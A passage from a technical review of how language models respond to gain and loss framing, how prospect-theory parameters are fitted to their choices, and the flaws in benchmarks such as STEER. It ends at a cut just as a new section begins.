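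The failure is arguably mild. Three labels divide a graded judgement, so a small shift can change the answer of a model close to a boundary. The risk rating rose by an average of only 0.29 points on a five-point scale. "Uncertain" may also be the best answer to many of these prompts, which rarely specify how good success or how bad failure would be. For example, an investor with a 60% chance of a "positive financial outcome" might make $10 or $100,000.

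If "uncertain" is the best answer, then "no" under loss wording is a mistake, because the model has gone from suspending judgement to advising against the action without any new information. Sher and McKenzie's objection could justify some of these changes if the wording implies that the client is reluctant. It is a weaker justification for rating the action itself as riskier, because the client's reluctance doesn't change the odds.

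The "uncertain" label also depends on how researchers set up the question. In *Beyond Binary Audits* (2026), four models approved pain treatment after surgery in nearly every case. When the researchers added a two-week option and a "none" option to otherwise unchanged cases, the accuracy of the models' dosage decisions, measured against an expert's label, fell by an average of 0.21. A version of FrameBench-HPS with only "yes" and "no" would force the models to choose one, and could produce many more reversals or very few.

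A model's answer can also depend on who is asking. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* presented 67 brain aneurysm cases to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. None of the three hedged when the cases were written in the third person, but Claude declined to commit in 13 cases when an anxious patient described them in the first person. FrameBench-HPS uses only first-person templates, so its rate of "uncertain" answers may not apply when a doctor or lawyer asks about a patient or client.

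A change in the model's answer from "uncertain" to "no" does the least harm when the user reads the explanation and asks a follow-up question. It does more harm when software acts on the label alone, or when an organisation always states risks as failure rates. Because the shift is nearly always in the same direction, that organisation would get systematically more negative advice than one that states success rates.

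### Two remedies

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the effect, using the same 32 scenarios and three models as in the repeat test. The first, which they call probability canonicalization, rewrites the probability in a standard form before the model answers. The model reads one sentence giving both figures, whether the user mentioned a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of failure. The second, frame-robust prompting, keeps the user's words and adds an instruction to identify both probabilities and base the advice on them and the facts, whatever the wording.

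| Condition | Category change | Direct reversal | Average rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational prompt, no remedy | 34.2% | 0.52% | 0.36 |
| Added instruction | 22.8% | 1.56% | 0.15 |
| Standard form | 6.7% | 0.35% | −0.01 |

The standard form does far better because it removes the difference in wording, not because it makes the models less sensitive to wording. Once both wordings become the same sentence and the rest of the message stays fixed, the two prompts are identical. The remaining 6.7% is how often the models gave different answers to the same prompt, which is why it nearly matches the 7.1% from the repeat test.

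The remedy is still useful if a system can apply it reliably. The researchers knew where the probability was in every message and what its complement was. But a deployed system would have to find the probability in whatever the user typed, and some messages contain several probabilities or only a vague phrase such as "it probably won't work".

The results also don't show what advice the standard form produces. It gives both figures but may not be neutral, especially since it puts success first. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* found that people who saw survival figures, either alone or with mortality figures, were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only mortality figures. Running the standard form with failure first would show whether models have a similar bias. Clinicians already follow comparable advice with patients. NICE, which publishes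 guidelines for health services in England, suggests combining numbers with pictures so that people can see the positive and negative framing together.

The added instruction is a better test of the models themselves, because they still receive different wordings. It removed about a third of the category changes. Direct reversals went up, but there were too few to show a real increase. Instructions have had limited success against other biases too. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to judge guilt in criminal cases with the same evidence in different orders. Prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful thought or giving reasons had little consistent effect on the bias.

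Estimating probabilities accurately may not prevent irrelevant information from affecting a model's financial choices. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed models images unrelated to an investment and then asked them to choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points, but the models' estimates of the probability that the risky asset was good hardly changed and stayed close to the correct values.

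A third approach makes the model do the rewording. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) had eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters consider the opposite wording of a question about social stereotypes, draw up fairness guidelines and revise their first answer. On one benchmark, this cut the difference in bias between wordings by an average of 92%. But the correct answer to every question in that test was "Unknown", so anything that pushed the models towards "Unknown" would have reduced both the bias and the difference between wordings. Overall bias fell by 93%, which fits that explanation. Similarly, a model that answered "uncertain" to every FrameBench-HPS prompt would never change category, but it would give no advice.

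## Fitting prospect theory's curves to model answers

The tests described so far check whether a rule allows both of two answers. Researchers can also collect dozens of answers and find the prospect theory curves that best reproduce them. This gives four numbers: the exponents a and b, which set how quickly sensitivity to extra gains and losses falls; the loss aversion L; and the weighting parameter g. If these numbers described a settled preference, they would predict a model's recommendation in a new case.

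### From a list of sure amounts to a curve

Suppose a researcher wants to know what a 50% chance of $100 is worth to a model. The researcher offers seven sure amounts, from $20 to $80 in steps of $10, and the model accepts or rejects each one in place of the gamble. If it rejects $20 and $30 but accepts $40 and above, its switching point lies between $30 and $40, and the researcher uses the midpoint, $35, as its certainty equivalent. If the answers vary, the researcher repeats the list many times and looks for the amount that the model accepts in half the runs.

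Under prospect theory, the certainty equivalent c has the same value as the gamble:

c^a = w(0.5) × 100^a.

This is one equation with two unknowns, a and the g inside w. An exponent of 0.66 with undistorted probabilities gives $35, but so does an exponent of 1 with g at about 0.50. We can't tell from this answer whether the model is discounting large amounts of money or underweighting a 50% chance.

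A gamble with a different probability distinguishes between the two explanations. For a 10% chance of $100, the bent value curve predicts a certainty equivalent of about $3 and the bent weighting curve predicts about $20. If the model's choices on the second list imply $15, the values that fit both lists are a = 0.87 and g = 0.57, close to the human medians from 1992.

With more gambles than parameters, no set of parameter values will match every answer exactly. Nonlinear regression then finds the values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed certainty equivalents. The estimates can be sensitive to a single answer. If the second answer had been $10 instead of $15, a would have been 0.76 and g would have been 0.68.

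### Why loss questions alone cannot measure loss aversion

The same procedure works for losses, but it cannot estimate L, because L multiplies the sure loss and the gamble equally and so cancels out.

Choice shares don't solve the problem. Under the logistic rule, the share of runs in which a model picks an option is

1 / (1 + exp(−s × D)),

where D is the option's advantage in value and s is the model's decisiveness, or how strongly a given advantage affects its choice. When every outcome is a loss, D contains L as a factor, so the share depends only on the product s × L. If an option wins 73% of runs when s and L are both 1, raising L to 2.25 lifts its share to 90%. Raising s to 2.25 does exactly the same. A model that seems to care a lot about losses may just be answering less randomly.

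Questions about gains are enough to estimate s, but using that value for losses assumes that the model is equally decisive about both. Bets that mix a gain with a loss work better, because in them a higher L can change which option the model prefers, not only how often it picks the option it already preferred.

### Estimates from 2024

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) used lists of seven sure amounts for gambles on gains, losses and mixtures of the two, and ran each list 100 times. Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed a preliminary check, which required at least 80% of a model's answers to have a single switching point. The others too often accepted and rejected amounts in an order that no preference could explain.

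With gains, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were both less risk averse than people and showed no distortion of probabilities. With losses, GPT-4 Turbo sought risk, as people tend to, while GPT-4 avoided it. GPT-4 Turbo was also less reliable on losses and sometimes took more risk than its own stated strategy implied, so part of its risk seeking may have been error.

The prompt probably pushed both models towards risk neutrality by stating the expected value. The example that Ross and colleagues print describes a 10% chance of losing $50 and a 90% chance of losing $100, then states the expected value, −$95. The list of sure losses can also be coarse. In this example the two largest are $82.29 and $100, so a chooser who is mildly risk seeking, risk neutral or mildly risk averse would give the same seven answers.

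In *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024) adapted a questionnaire that economists had used in Vietnam. It has three lists of choices between option A and option B. Two lists involve only gains, and the third includes both gains and losses. For each list, the model gave the last row in which it chose A before switching to B. Each switching point gives two inequalities that the parameters must satisfy, and the estimate is the midpoint of the range that satisfies all of them. Three commercial models each completed the lists 300 times, and then again with a description of a person added, such as their age, sex, education and where they lived.

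| Model | Exponent (alone / with a persona) | Loss aversion L (alone / with a persona) | Weighting parameter (alone / with a persona) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4-Turbo | 0.40 / 0.74 | 1.48 / 1.46 | 1.18 / 0.85 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.69 / 0.66 | 6.32 / 2.60 | 0.76 / 0.64 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.50 / 0.25 | 2.33 / 2.72 | 0.88 / 1.22 |
| People | 0.52 | 3.47 | 0.69 |

The exponents here are one minus the paper's risk parameter, which puts them on the same scale as a. The weighting formula differs from the 1992 one, but a value below 1 still means small probabilities get too much weight.

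All three models came out as risk averse, but the prompt made a risk-seeking result harder to obtain by requiring at least one A and one B in every list. In the second list, the options have equal expected values in the first row, and B's is higher in every later row. A risk-seeking chooser would therefore want B in every row, which the prompt didn't allow.

Adding a persona can legitimately change the answers, because the question is then about someone else. But the personas were drawn from the same mix of people for every model, and they made ChatGPT much less risk averse and Gemini much more risk averse. ChatGPT also went from underweighting small probabilities to overweighting them, while Gemini did the reverse.

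### Does the theory fit at all?

A regression returns a value for L even when the theory doesn't describe the answers. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, therefore also measured how well the theory fit. They used a version of the same questionnaire with 35 separate choices and asked each one 256 times at a temperature of 0.7. They required five open models to answer directly. They let GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason first but told them not to calculate expected values.

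A fit counted as reliable if its predicted choice shares were within 0.20 of the real ones on average and its pseudo-R², which measures the improvement over a coin toss, was at least 0.10.

| Model | Exponent | L | g | Average error | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
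| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| People | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.69 | – | – |

Five of the seven models passed, but passing doesn't guarantee sensible parameters. Qwen2.5 7B had the smallest error and an L of 0.01, which would mean that it gives losses almost no weight. The values 0.01 and 4.00 recur across the study's results, and its confidence intervals stop there too, so they are probably the limits of the fitting procedure's search range. GPT-5 mini's 4.00 also contradicts the paper's statement that every model was less loss averse than people.

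The pseudo-R² is also flawed because it partly measures how decisively a model chooses. If a model picked at random, the right prediction would be 50% for every choice. The pseudo-R² would then be zero even though the average error was also zero.

Differences in how decisively the models answer cause a more serious problem for the exponents. Wang and colleagues fixed s at 1 in the logistic rule, so these differences change the fitted curves instead. Suppose that a risk-neutral model faces the earlier choice between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45, and takes the gamble in 70% of runs. With an exponent of 1, the gamble's value is 6 units higher, and the rule predicts that the model will take it more than 99% of the time. If probabilities are undistorted, the exponent has to fall to about 0.72 to produce a 70% share. A risk-neutral model with noisy answers would then look risk averse. All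 seven exponents in the table lie between 0.43 and 0.60. Wang and colleagues read this as a consistent, human-like attitude to risk, but some of the agreement may come from fixing s.

### Words in place of numbers

Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when expressions of uncertainty, such as "maybe", replace numerical probabilities. They first estimated what probability each of 14 phrases corresponds to for each model. The model chose between a stated chance of winning $100 and a chance described by one of the phrases. They assigned the phrase the stated probability at which the model picked each option half the time.

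"Almost certain" ranged from 83% to 98% across the models. "Likely", which people put at about 80%, ranged from 5% for Qwen2.5 7B to 65% for Qwen2.5 32B. Nine of the 14 phrases, including "somewhat likely", came out at 5% or less for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It seems improbable that Gemini interprets "somewhat likely" as a 5% chance. A chooser who dislikes unknown odds would also choose a small stated chance over a vague phrase, and the method can't distinguish that dislike from a low reading of the phrase.

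For the five open models, the researchers also replaced the probabilities in the questionnaire with phrases of roughly matching value and fitted the curves again. They did this four times, changing which options contained phrases. The exponent of Qwen2.5 32B stayed between 0.56 and 0.65, but its L varied from 0.95 to 2.01. Mistral 7B's L was 0.57 with numerical probabilities and ranged from 0.01 to 2.26 with phrases. When both options contained phrases, the fit improved for Llama 3.1 8B, whose pseudo-R² rose from 0.09 to 0.34, and worsened for Qwen2.5 32B, whose pseudo-R² fell from 0.23 to 0.09. Some change was to be expected because the phrases matched the numbers only loosely, but a stable L shouldn't depend on how the odds are expressed.

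### A preference map without a formula

Estimating parameters assumes that the curves have the right general shape. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, avoided this assumption when testing Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. Every gamble paid $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities varied. Each time the model chose between two gambles, a new random gamble replaced the one it rejected. Over 3,000 choices, the gambles that the model favoured appeared more often, so their frequencies showed its preferences.

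Expected utility theory predicts that equally appealing gambles lie on straight parallel lines across this map, while prospect theory predicts lines that fan out. Gemma's map resembled neither prediction. This is weaker evidence than a failed regression because Zhu and colleagues compared the maps by eye and drew prospect theory's prediction with a single set of human-like parameters. Other parameters might have matched Gemma's map more closely.

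They also asked Gemma for the most it would pay to play each gamble, starting with $100. The map based on these prices was coarser and looked quite different from the one based on choices, although the model and the gambles were the same.

### Attitudes to risk in the scores behind an answer

An open model's internal scores give more information than its final choices. Before a model writes a token, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between portfolios A and B and recorded the gap between the scores of the two letters. Measuring this gap once replaces hundreds of repeated runs. For five commercial models whose scores they couldn't see, they estimated the same quantities from repeated choices.

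Each portfolio came with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely returns vary. Buchanan and Foster didn't use prospect theory's curves. They assumed that a portfolio has the value

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²),

with μ and σ in percent, and that the gap in scores is κ × (V_A − V_B). A positive β means risk aversion, and κ plays the part of decisiveness. Multiplying every gap by the same number changes κ and leaves β alone, because β is a ratio of two regression coefficients. When only choices are visible, the data reveal κ divided by the temperature, so an experimenter who doesn't know the temperature can't recover κ, but can still recover β. Across the twelve models, κ ranged from 0.04 to 1.48, which suggests that fixing decisiveness at one value for all models is unsafe.

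All twelve models were risk averse. They never preferred a portfolio that was worse on both return and risk, and their rankings rarely formed a cycle. The size of β was much less reliable. Buchanan and Foster repeated the estimates for the seven open models with two other prompts, one that presented the figures compactly and one with slightly different wording. They also let four of the models reason before answering.

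| Model | β × 1,000, original prompt | Compact prompt | Reworded prompt | Original prompt, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 | – |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 | – |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

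These differences are large enough to change the models' advice. For example, one portfolio might have a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and another a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30%. A chooser prefers the safer one if β × 1,000 is above 5.7. The fitted values imply that Ministral 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B would recommend the safer portfolio under the original prompt and the riskier one under the compact prompt. Llama 3.1 8B goes from the second most risk averse of the seven models to almost risk neutral.

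Gemma 4 31B has nearly the same β under all three prompts. However, adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two, which shouldn't matter, changed its odds of choosing one of the original pair over the other more than it did for any other model.

Buchanan and Foster also checked that their method can recover a known preference. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow the formula, one with β × 1,000 set to 0.1 and the other with it set to 4.5, then estimated the value from portfolios the models hadn't seen in training. The estimates were 0.09 and 4.56, so the shifts between prompts in the table are unlikely to come from a faulty estimator.

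### Rated feelings and actual choices

Economists infer the value function from choices. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (October 2026) compares this inferred function with a more direct measure. Models rated, from −50 to +50, how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, and separately chose between gambles and sure amounts over the same range.

When each outcome was rated in a separate conversation, the ratings of all nine conversational and reasoning models in the main experiment followed sharply bent curves, with exponents of 0.37 or less, so even a few pence drew strong ratings. Eight of the nine rated the feeling from a gain as stronger than the feeling from an equal loss, the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at about +50 and losses of the same size at about −26.

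Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated all the outcomes together in a single prompt. Their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, which makes the curves almost straight. The advantage for gains disappeared in GPT-5 nano and became a slight advantage for losses in Kimi K2.5. A model that rates one amount at a time has no indication of how large the others will be, so it may use up most of the scale on a small amount.

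The choices showed neither the extreme curves nor the stronger reaction to gains. Five of the models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value. Prospect theory gave the best fit for eight of the nine models, mainly because it could also account for a preference for the sure amount when expected values were equal. The estimates of L ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, well below the human estimate of 2.25. Curves built from a model's own ratings didn't reliably predict its choices better than curves based on money, so it would be a mistake to treat the ratings as the values behind the choices.

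### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

An 80% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $32 both have an expected value of $8. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose the safer gamble in such a pair but ask a higher price for the riskier one. A 2026 experiment tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 for this preference reversal. It used 28 such pairs and eight control pairs in which one gamble was clearly better, with three prompt formats and each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings. The models made the choice and set each of the two prices in separate conversations, repeated ten times, for 25,920 calls in all.

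The two answers are inconsistent with each other, although neither is wrong by itself. A gamble's price is supposed to be its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is as good as the gamble, so if the safer gamble is better, its price must be higher. This holds under both expected utility theory and prospect theory, as long as the same curves apply to both questions.

Let c be the share of runs in which a model chooses the safer gamble and v the share in which it prices that gamble higher. The chance that a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices disagree is

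c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

In the main format, with reasoning at its lowest, this rate averaged 48.4%. That figure means little alone, because random answers would give 50%. The direction of the disagreements is more informative. In 38.9% of cases the model chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher, and in 9.5% it did the opposite. The difference is the average of c − v, so the models chose the safer gamble about 29 percentage points more often than they priced it higher. Sampling error in c and v tends to cancel out in this average.

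At the highest reasoning settings, the rate of disagreement fell to 30.7% and the difference fell to about 20 points. All four models improved, Claude Opus 4.7 the most and GPT-5.5 the least. Disagreement was rare on the control pairs, so the models could compare gambles well enough when the choice involved no trade-off.

A gap between c and v isn't always a reversal. A model that chooses the safer gamble in 90% of runs and prices it higher in 60% favours it both times, though less often when pricing. Under the strong test used for the certainty effect, a reversal would require the majority to flip. The gap's steady direction still suggests that the two questions draw on different features of the gambles. The model may give more weight to the $32 when asked for a price in dollars and more to the 80% when asked to choose.

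The fitted curves can therefore depend on whether a model is asked to choose between gambles or to price them. Suppose it chooses an 80% chance of $10 over a 25% chance of $32, but prices the second gamble higher. An exponent of 0.5 with undistorted probabilities could fit the choice, since it makes the first gamble worth $6.40 and the second $2. Fitting the prices would require something like the 1992 medians, which make the gambles worth about $5.70 and $7.90. Each set of curves would wrongly predict the response it wasn't fitted to.

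### A stable preference or a summary of one prompt?

In the two 2024 studies, Ross and colleagues found GPT-4 Turbo less risk averse than people for gains, while Jia and colleagues found it more risk averse. The studies may have used different versions of the model, and they certainly used different human benchmarks. They also asked their questions in different ways. Results for GPT-4o also differ between studies. Its certainty equivalents in the 2025 study of personality traits were close to risk neutral, but in the portfolio choices of Buchanan and Foster it was the most risk averse of the five commercial models.

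Models are more consistent in whether they avoid risk over gains than in how strongly they avoid it. β was positive for all seven open models under all three prompts, and most models in the October 2026 study took the sure amount when expected values were equal. A model that answers without much reasoning will probably be mildly cautious about gains. Loss aversion shows no similar pattern. Estimates of L range from 0.01 to 6.32, and they change within a single model when phrases replace numbers or the prompt includes a persona.

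On this evidence, a fitted parameter is best treated as a summary of how one model answered one kind of question. A stronger interpretation could be justified if the parameter also predicted answers it wasn't fitted to. A researcher could estimate the curves from a model's choices under one prompt, then use them without refitting to predict the prices the same model puts on gambles and its choices under a reworded prompt. Most of these studies instead refit the curves for each condition, which shows how far the parameters move but lets each new set of curves adapt to the answers it is supposed to explain.

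## Whether models are less consistent about gains than about losses

Estimates of loss aversion vary too much to show whether a model's choices are more consistent for gains or for losses. In STEER, the benchmark of economic rationality that includes the $50 reflection item, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.079 for consistent attitudes to risk when payoffs are positive and 0.390 when they are negative. On that scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model appears more consistent about losses, but the gap could arise because the two scores come from different kinds of test.

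### How STEER works

Raman and colleagues divided rational decision making into 64 "elements of rationality", abilities that range from adding two numbers to finding an equilibrium in a game. The elements fall into four settings: basic skills such as arithmetic and logic, decisions by one agent, decisions whose results depend on other agents, and decisions on behalf of a group. The elements about biases under uncertainty include avoiding the certainty effect, avoiding the reflection effect, and avoiding the gambler's fallacy (the belief that a coin is due for tails after a run of heads).

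The label "independence over lotteries" in the list is misleading, because that element tests whether a third option changes someone's preference between the first two, which is a different rule from the independence axiom. The certainty element is the one that tests the axiom.

The researchers wrote question templates by hand, each with instructions and an example, and had GPT-4 Turbo generate variations on them. The templates differ in subject (such as medicine or job offers) and in difficulty, from grade 0 to grade 13. Each combination of element, subject and grade has five templates, and each element has between 10 and 40 in total. A program removed badly formatted questions, then two people checked a tenth of the rest and accepted 98.54% of that sample. This left 24,500 multiple-choice questions for 49 of the elements, an average of 500 per element.

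The paper counts 14 models, all at least three years old by December 2026. They include GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and open models from the Llama and Falcon families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. All of them answered at temperature zero. The main measure, normalised accuracy, is

s = (a − r) / r,

where a is the share of correct answers and r is the share that random guessing would get right. Raman and colleagues give its range as −1 to 1, which is correct when each question has two options and r is 0.5. A score s then corresponds to an accuracy of (1 + s)/2.

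GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall average, 0.33, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo with 0.31. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters didn't reliably do better than guessing. For the group of biases under uncertainty, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.377 and GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.173.

### The effect of explaining the answer

The researchers also had the models explain their reasoning, either in the same reply as the answer or in a separate call before choosing an option. Every model improved overall, and some of the largest improvements were on biases under uncertainty. The accuracies in this table assume two options per question.

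| GPT-4 Turbo | Score, answer only | Score, with explanation | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the certainty effect | 0.079 | 0.508 | 54% | 75% |
| Avoiding the reflection effect | 0.390 | 0.865 | 70% | 93% |

Explaining the answer raised both scores, but the gap between them grew from 0.311 to 0.357. The model's error rate fell by about half on the certainty items and by more than three quarters on the reflection items.

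Calculating expected values could account for the improvement on the certainty items. In the $30 example, the riskier option has the higher expected value in both pairs, so a model that chooses by expected value will pick it both times and pass. The same calculation doesn't favor either option in the $50 reflection item, because their expected values are equal. If the other reflection items are similar, the improvement there must have another cause. Perhaps the model writes down a reason for its first choice, such as avoiding risk, and then applies it to the second.

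A model can write out a calculation correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Rationality Report Cards* (Leyton-Brown, 2024), a set of talk slides by one of the STEER researchers, reports that GPT-4 Turbo correctly valued one job offer at $96,480 and another at $95,684.56, then declared the second one higher. The model consistently struggled with job-market problems, and the certainty items include some of these, so a few of its remaining errors may come from comparing numbers badly.

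Newer evidence also favours working through a problem before answering. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models with thinking switched on did reliably better on tests of rationality axioms. When models answered directly, their choices often hardly depended on the difference in expected value. The study also suggests that consistency can mean little. When the researchers steered models towards fearful answers, one method made Qwen3-8B almost never gamble. A model in that state would pass nearly any test of consistency about risk, because it would almost always take the safer option.

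### Two scores from two kinds of test

STEER's illustrations of the certainty and reflection elements don't match its definitions, which can make GPT-4 Turbo look less consistent about gains. It defines the certainty element as consistency towards risk when payoffs are positive, and the reflection element as the same thing when payoffs are negative. Four of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problems (3, 4, 3′ and 4′) show the mismatch. Each is a choice between 3,000 and a riskier 4,000.

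| | Sure 3,000, or 80% chance of 4,000 | 25% chance of 3,000, or 20% chance of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | Problem 3: 80% took the safer option | Problem 4: 35% took the safer option |
| Losses | Problem 3′: 8% took the safer option | Problem 4′: 58% took the safer option |

Comparing the two problems in a row tests the independence axiom with the sign held fixed, while comparing the two in a column tests for reflection with the probabilities held fixed. STEER's certainty item has the structure of the top row, since both of its choices involve gains. Its reflection item has the structure of the left-hand column, since it offers a choice between a sure gain and a gamble, then between a sure loss and a gamble. Testing whether a model is less consistent about gains than about losses requires comparing the top row with the bottom row, and neither of the illustrated items covers the bottom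 row.

A model's score in the left-hand column can therefore differ greatly from its consistency about losses. The next table shows how three imaginary choosers would score.

| Chooser | Certainty item | Reflection item | Consistent within losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the safer option in every gain and the riskier one in every loss | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| Takes any sure outcome, and the riskier option when nothing is sure | Fail | Pass | No |
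| Follows the majority of people in 1979 | Fail | Fail | No |

Taken at face value, the scores would make the first chooser seem consistent about gains and inconsistent about losses, although it never violates the independence axiom. The second chooser would seem to err only with gains, although it makes the same error with losses. GPT-4 Turbo's scores would fit a model that sometimes chooses like the second chooser.

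The reflection items may also be easier to answer consistently. Both choices in the $50 item include a sure option, so a model can match its answers by taking that option both times or refusing it both times. In the $30 item, the scaled pair has no sure option. The model has to match a 25% chance of $30 to the sure $30, which requires it to work out that the probabilities of both options were reduced by the same factor. A model that copied its first answer by matching words would therefore be more consistent on the reflection items, even if the difference between gains and losses had no effect on its answers.

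How the researchers marked the answers matters just as much. Every question in STEER has exactly one correct option, but two choices allow four combinations of answers, two of which are consistent. One solution is to tell the model which option it chose first and mark only the second choice. Leyton-Brown shows this version for another element, the endowment effect, along with a version in which the model makes the first choice itself. Telling the model its first choice tests whether it can work out what consistency requires of somebody with a given preference, while the other version tests the model's own choices.

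Another solution is to mark the risk-neutral answer as correct, as Raman and colleagues generally do when the axioms don't settle a question. On the certainty items, that rule would penalise a model for taking the safer option in both pairs, even though those choices are consistent, so a score near zero could come from caution. Raman and colleagues released all the models' outputs, so others can check which method each item used and whether any reflection items compare two choices between losses. If many do, the objection to the face-value reading is weaker.

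The topics of the questions could add to the gap. Leyton-Brown's slides break down the certainty scores by gambling, jobs and medicine. He labels the worst topic for eight models, which was medicine for five, jobs for three and gambling for none. Raman and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo became erratic on medical questions when they tested another element, and they suspected its safety training was the cause. If the reflection questions were about money more often than the certainty questions, the model would have had an advantage on them unrelated to losses.

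Chance is harder to rule out than it would be if the questions were independent. With 500 independent questions per element, a 16-point difference in accuracy would be about five standard errors. But questions from the same template are similar, so a model may get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. In the extreme case, the effective sample size is the number of templates, and the standard error would be about 21 points with 10 templates per element, or about 11 with 40. The actual standard error is probably somewhere between the independent case and this extreme.

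### A test that changes only the sign

A fair comparison would run the common-ratio test twice, once with gains and once with the same amounts as losses. That means asking all four questions in the grid for each item, in separate conversations and with the options in both orders. The model is consistent about gains on an item if it prefers the same amount, 3,000 or 4,000, in both problems in the top row, and consistent about losses if it does so in the bottom row. Let C(gains) and C(losses) be the shares of items on which it is consistent. The asymmetry is

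A = C(gains) − C(losses).

A negative value means the model is less consistent about gains. The same answers also include the reflection test, in the left-hand column, so the researcher could see how much of a gap like the one in STEER comes from switching tests.

The table gives an example with invented numbers, in which two models, X and Y, each answer 100 items. It shows their choices first in the certainty pair and then in the scaled pair.

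| Invented results | Safer both times | Riskier both times | Safer, then riskier | Riskier, then safer | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, gains | 22 | 38 | 34 | 6 | 60% |
| X, losses | 18 | 52 | 8 | 22 | 70% |
| Y, gains | 28 | 44 | 28 | 0 | 72% |
| Y, losses | 18 | 52 | 8 | 22 | 70% |

Model X has an asymmetry of −10 points and model Y has an asymmetry of +2. With 100 items, the standard error is roughly 7 points, so neither figure would be convincing. With 1,000 items, it would be about 2 points, which is small enough to establish an asymmetry like X's.

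The example also shows why pooled shares can't answer the question. Among gains, X and Y both take the safer option in 56% of certainty pairs and 28% of scaled pairs. Their shares for losses are identical too. A paper that reported only these shares would make the models look the same, although only one of them is less consistent about gains than about losses. The shares show how many items fell on each side in each question, but not which items switched sides.

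The human shares from 1979 have the same limitation. If one group of people had answered both problems in each pair, between 45% and 85% would have switched for gains and between 50% and 66% for losses. The asymmetry for people, measured as the switching rate for losses minus the rate for gains, could therefore be between −35 and +21 percentage points.

### Three complications

Two answers from one person form a natural pair, but when a model answers two questions in separate conversations, nothing links the seventh run of one question to the seventh run of the other. Asking both questions in a single prompt links the answers. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) does this with paired scenarios, instructs the model to treat the second as completely separate, and classifies the responses as rational, human-like or other. But the first answer is still in the model's context when it writes the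 second, and the instruction may not fully remove that answer's influence. Researchers can instead keep the conversations separate, run each question many times, and classify the pair of questions by the majority answer to each.

Comparing majority choices also prevents loss aversion from creating an asymmetry through noise. Noise can make a consistent chooser look inconsistent, as Echenique and Tserenjigmid stress, but it affects choices less when more is at stake. Suppose that a model obeys expected utility theory, chooses by the logistic rule and gives losses 2.25 times the weight of gains. If it takes its preferred option in 88% of runs of the certainty pair with gains, randomly matched runs of its two questions will agree 59% of the time for gains and 75% of the time for losses. The asymmetry is −16 points, even though the model's preferences are consistent. The gap in accuracy between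 GPT-4 Turbo's two STEER scores happens to be about the same size. The curves fitted in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* bend about equally for gains and losses and differ mainly in scale. A difference in scale can affect noise without changing the preferred option.

Finally, the result depends on the amounts. With the 1992 median parameters and a riskier amount of 4,000, a chooser switches between the two gain problems when the smaller amount is between about 2,270 and 3,540. For losses, the range is about 2,530 to 3,440. If a researcher drew the smaller amount evenly from 2,000 to 4,000, this chooser would be consistent on 37% of the gain items and 55% of the loss items. Prospect theory with those parameters predicts this asymmetry of −18 points because the students' probability weighting was slightly more distorted for gains. At the classic 3,000, the chooser switches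 for both gains and losses, so a test with only that amount would show no asymmetry. A model that is less consistent about gains might just show the same pattern as people.

### What GPT-3 and the wording studies add

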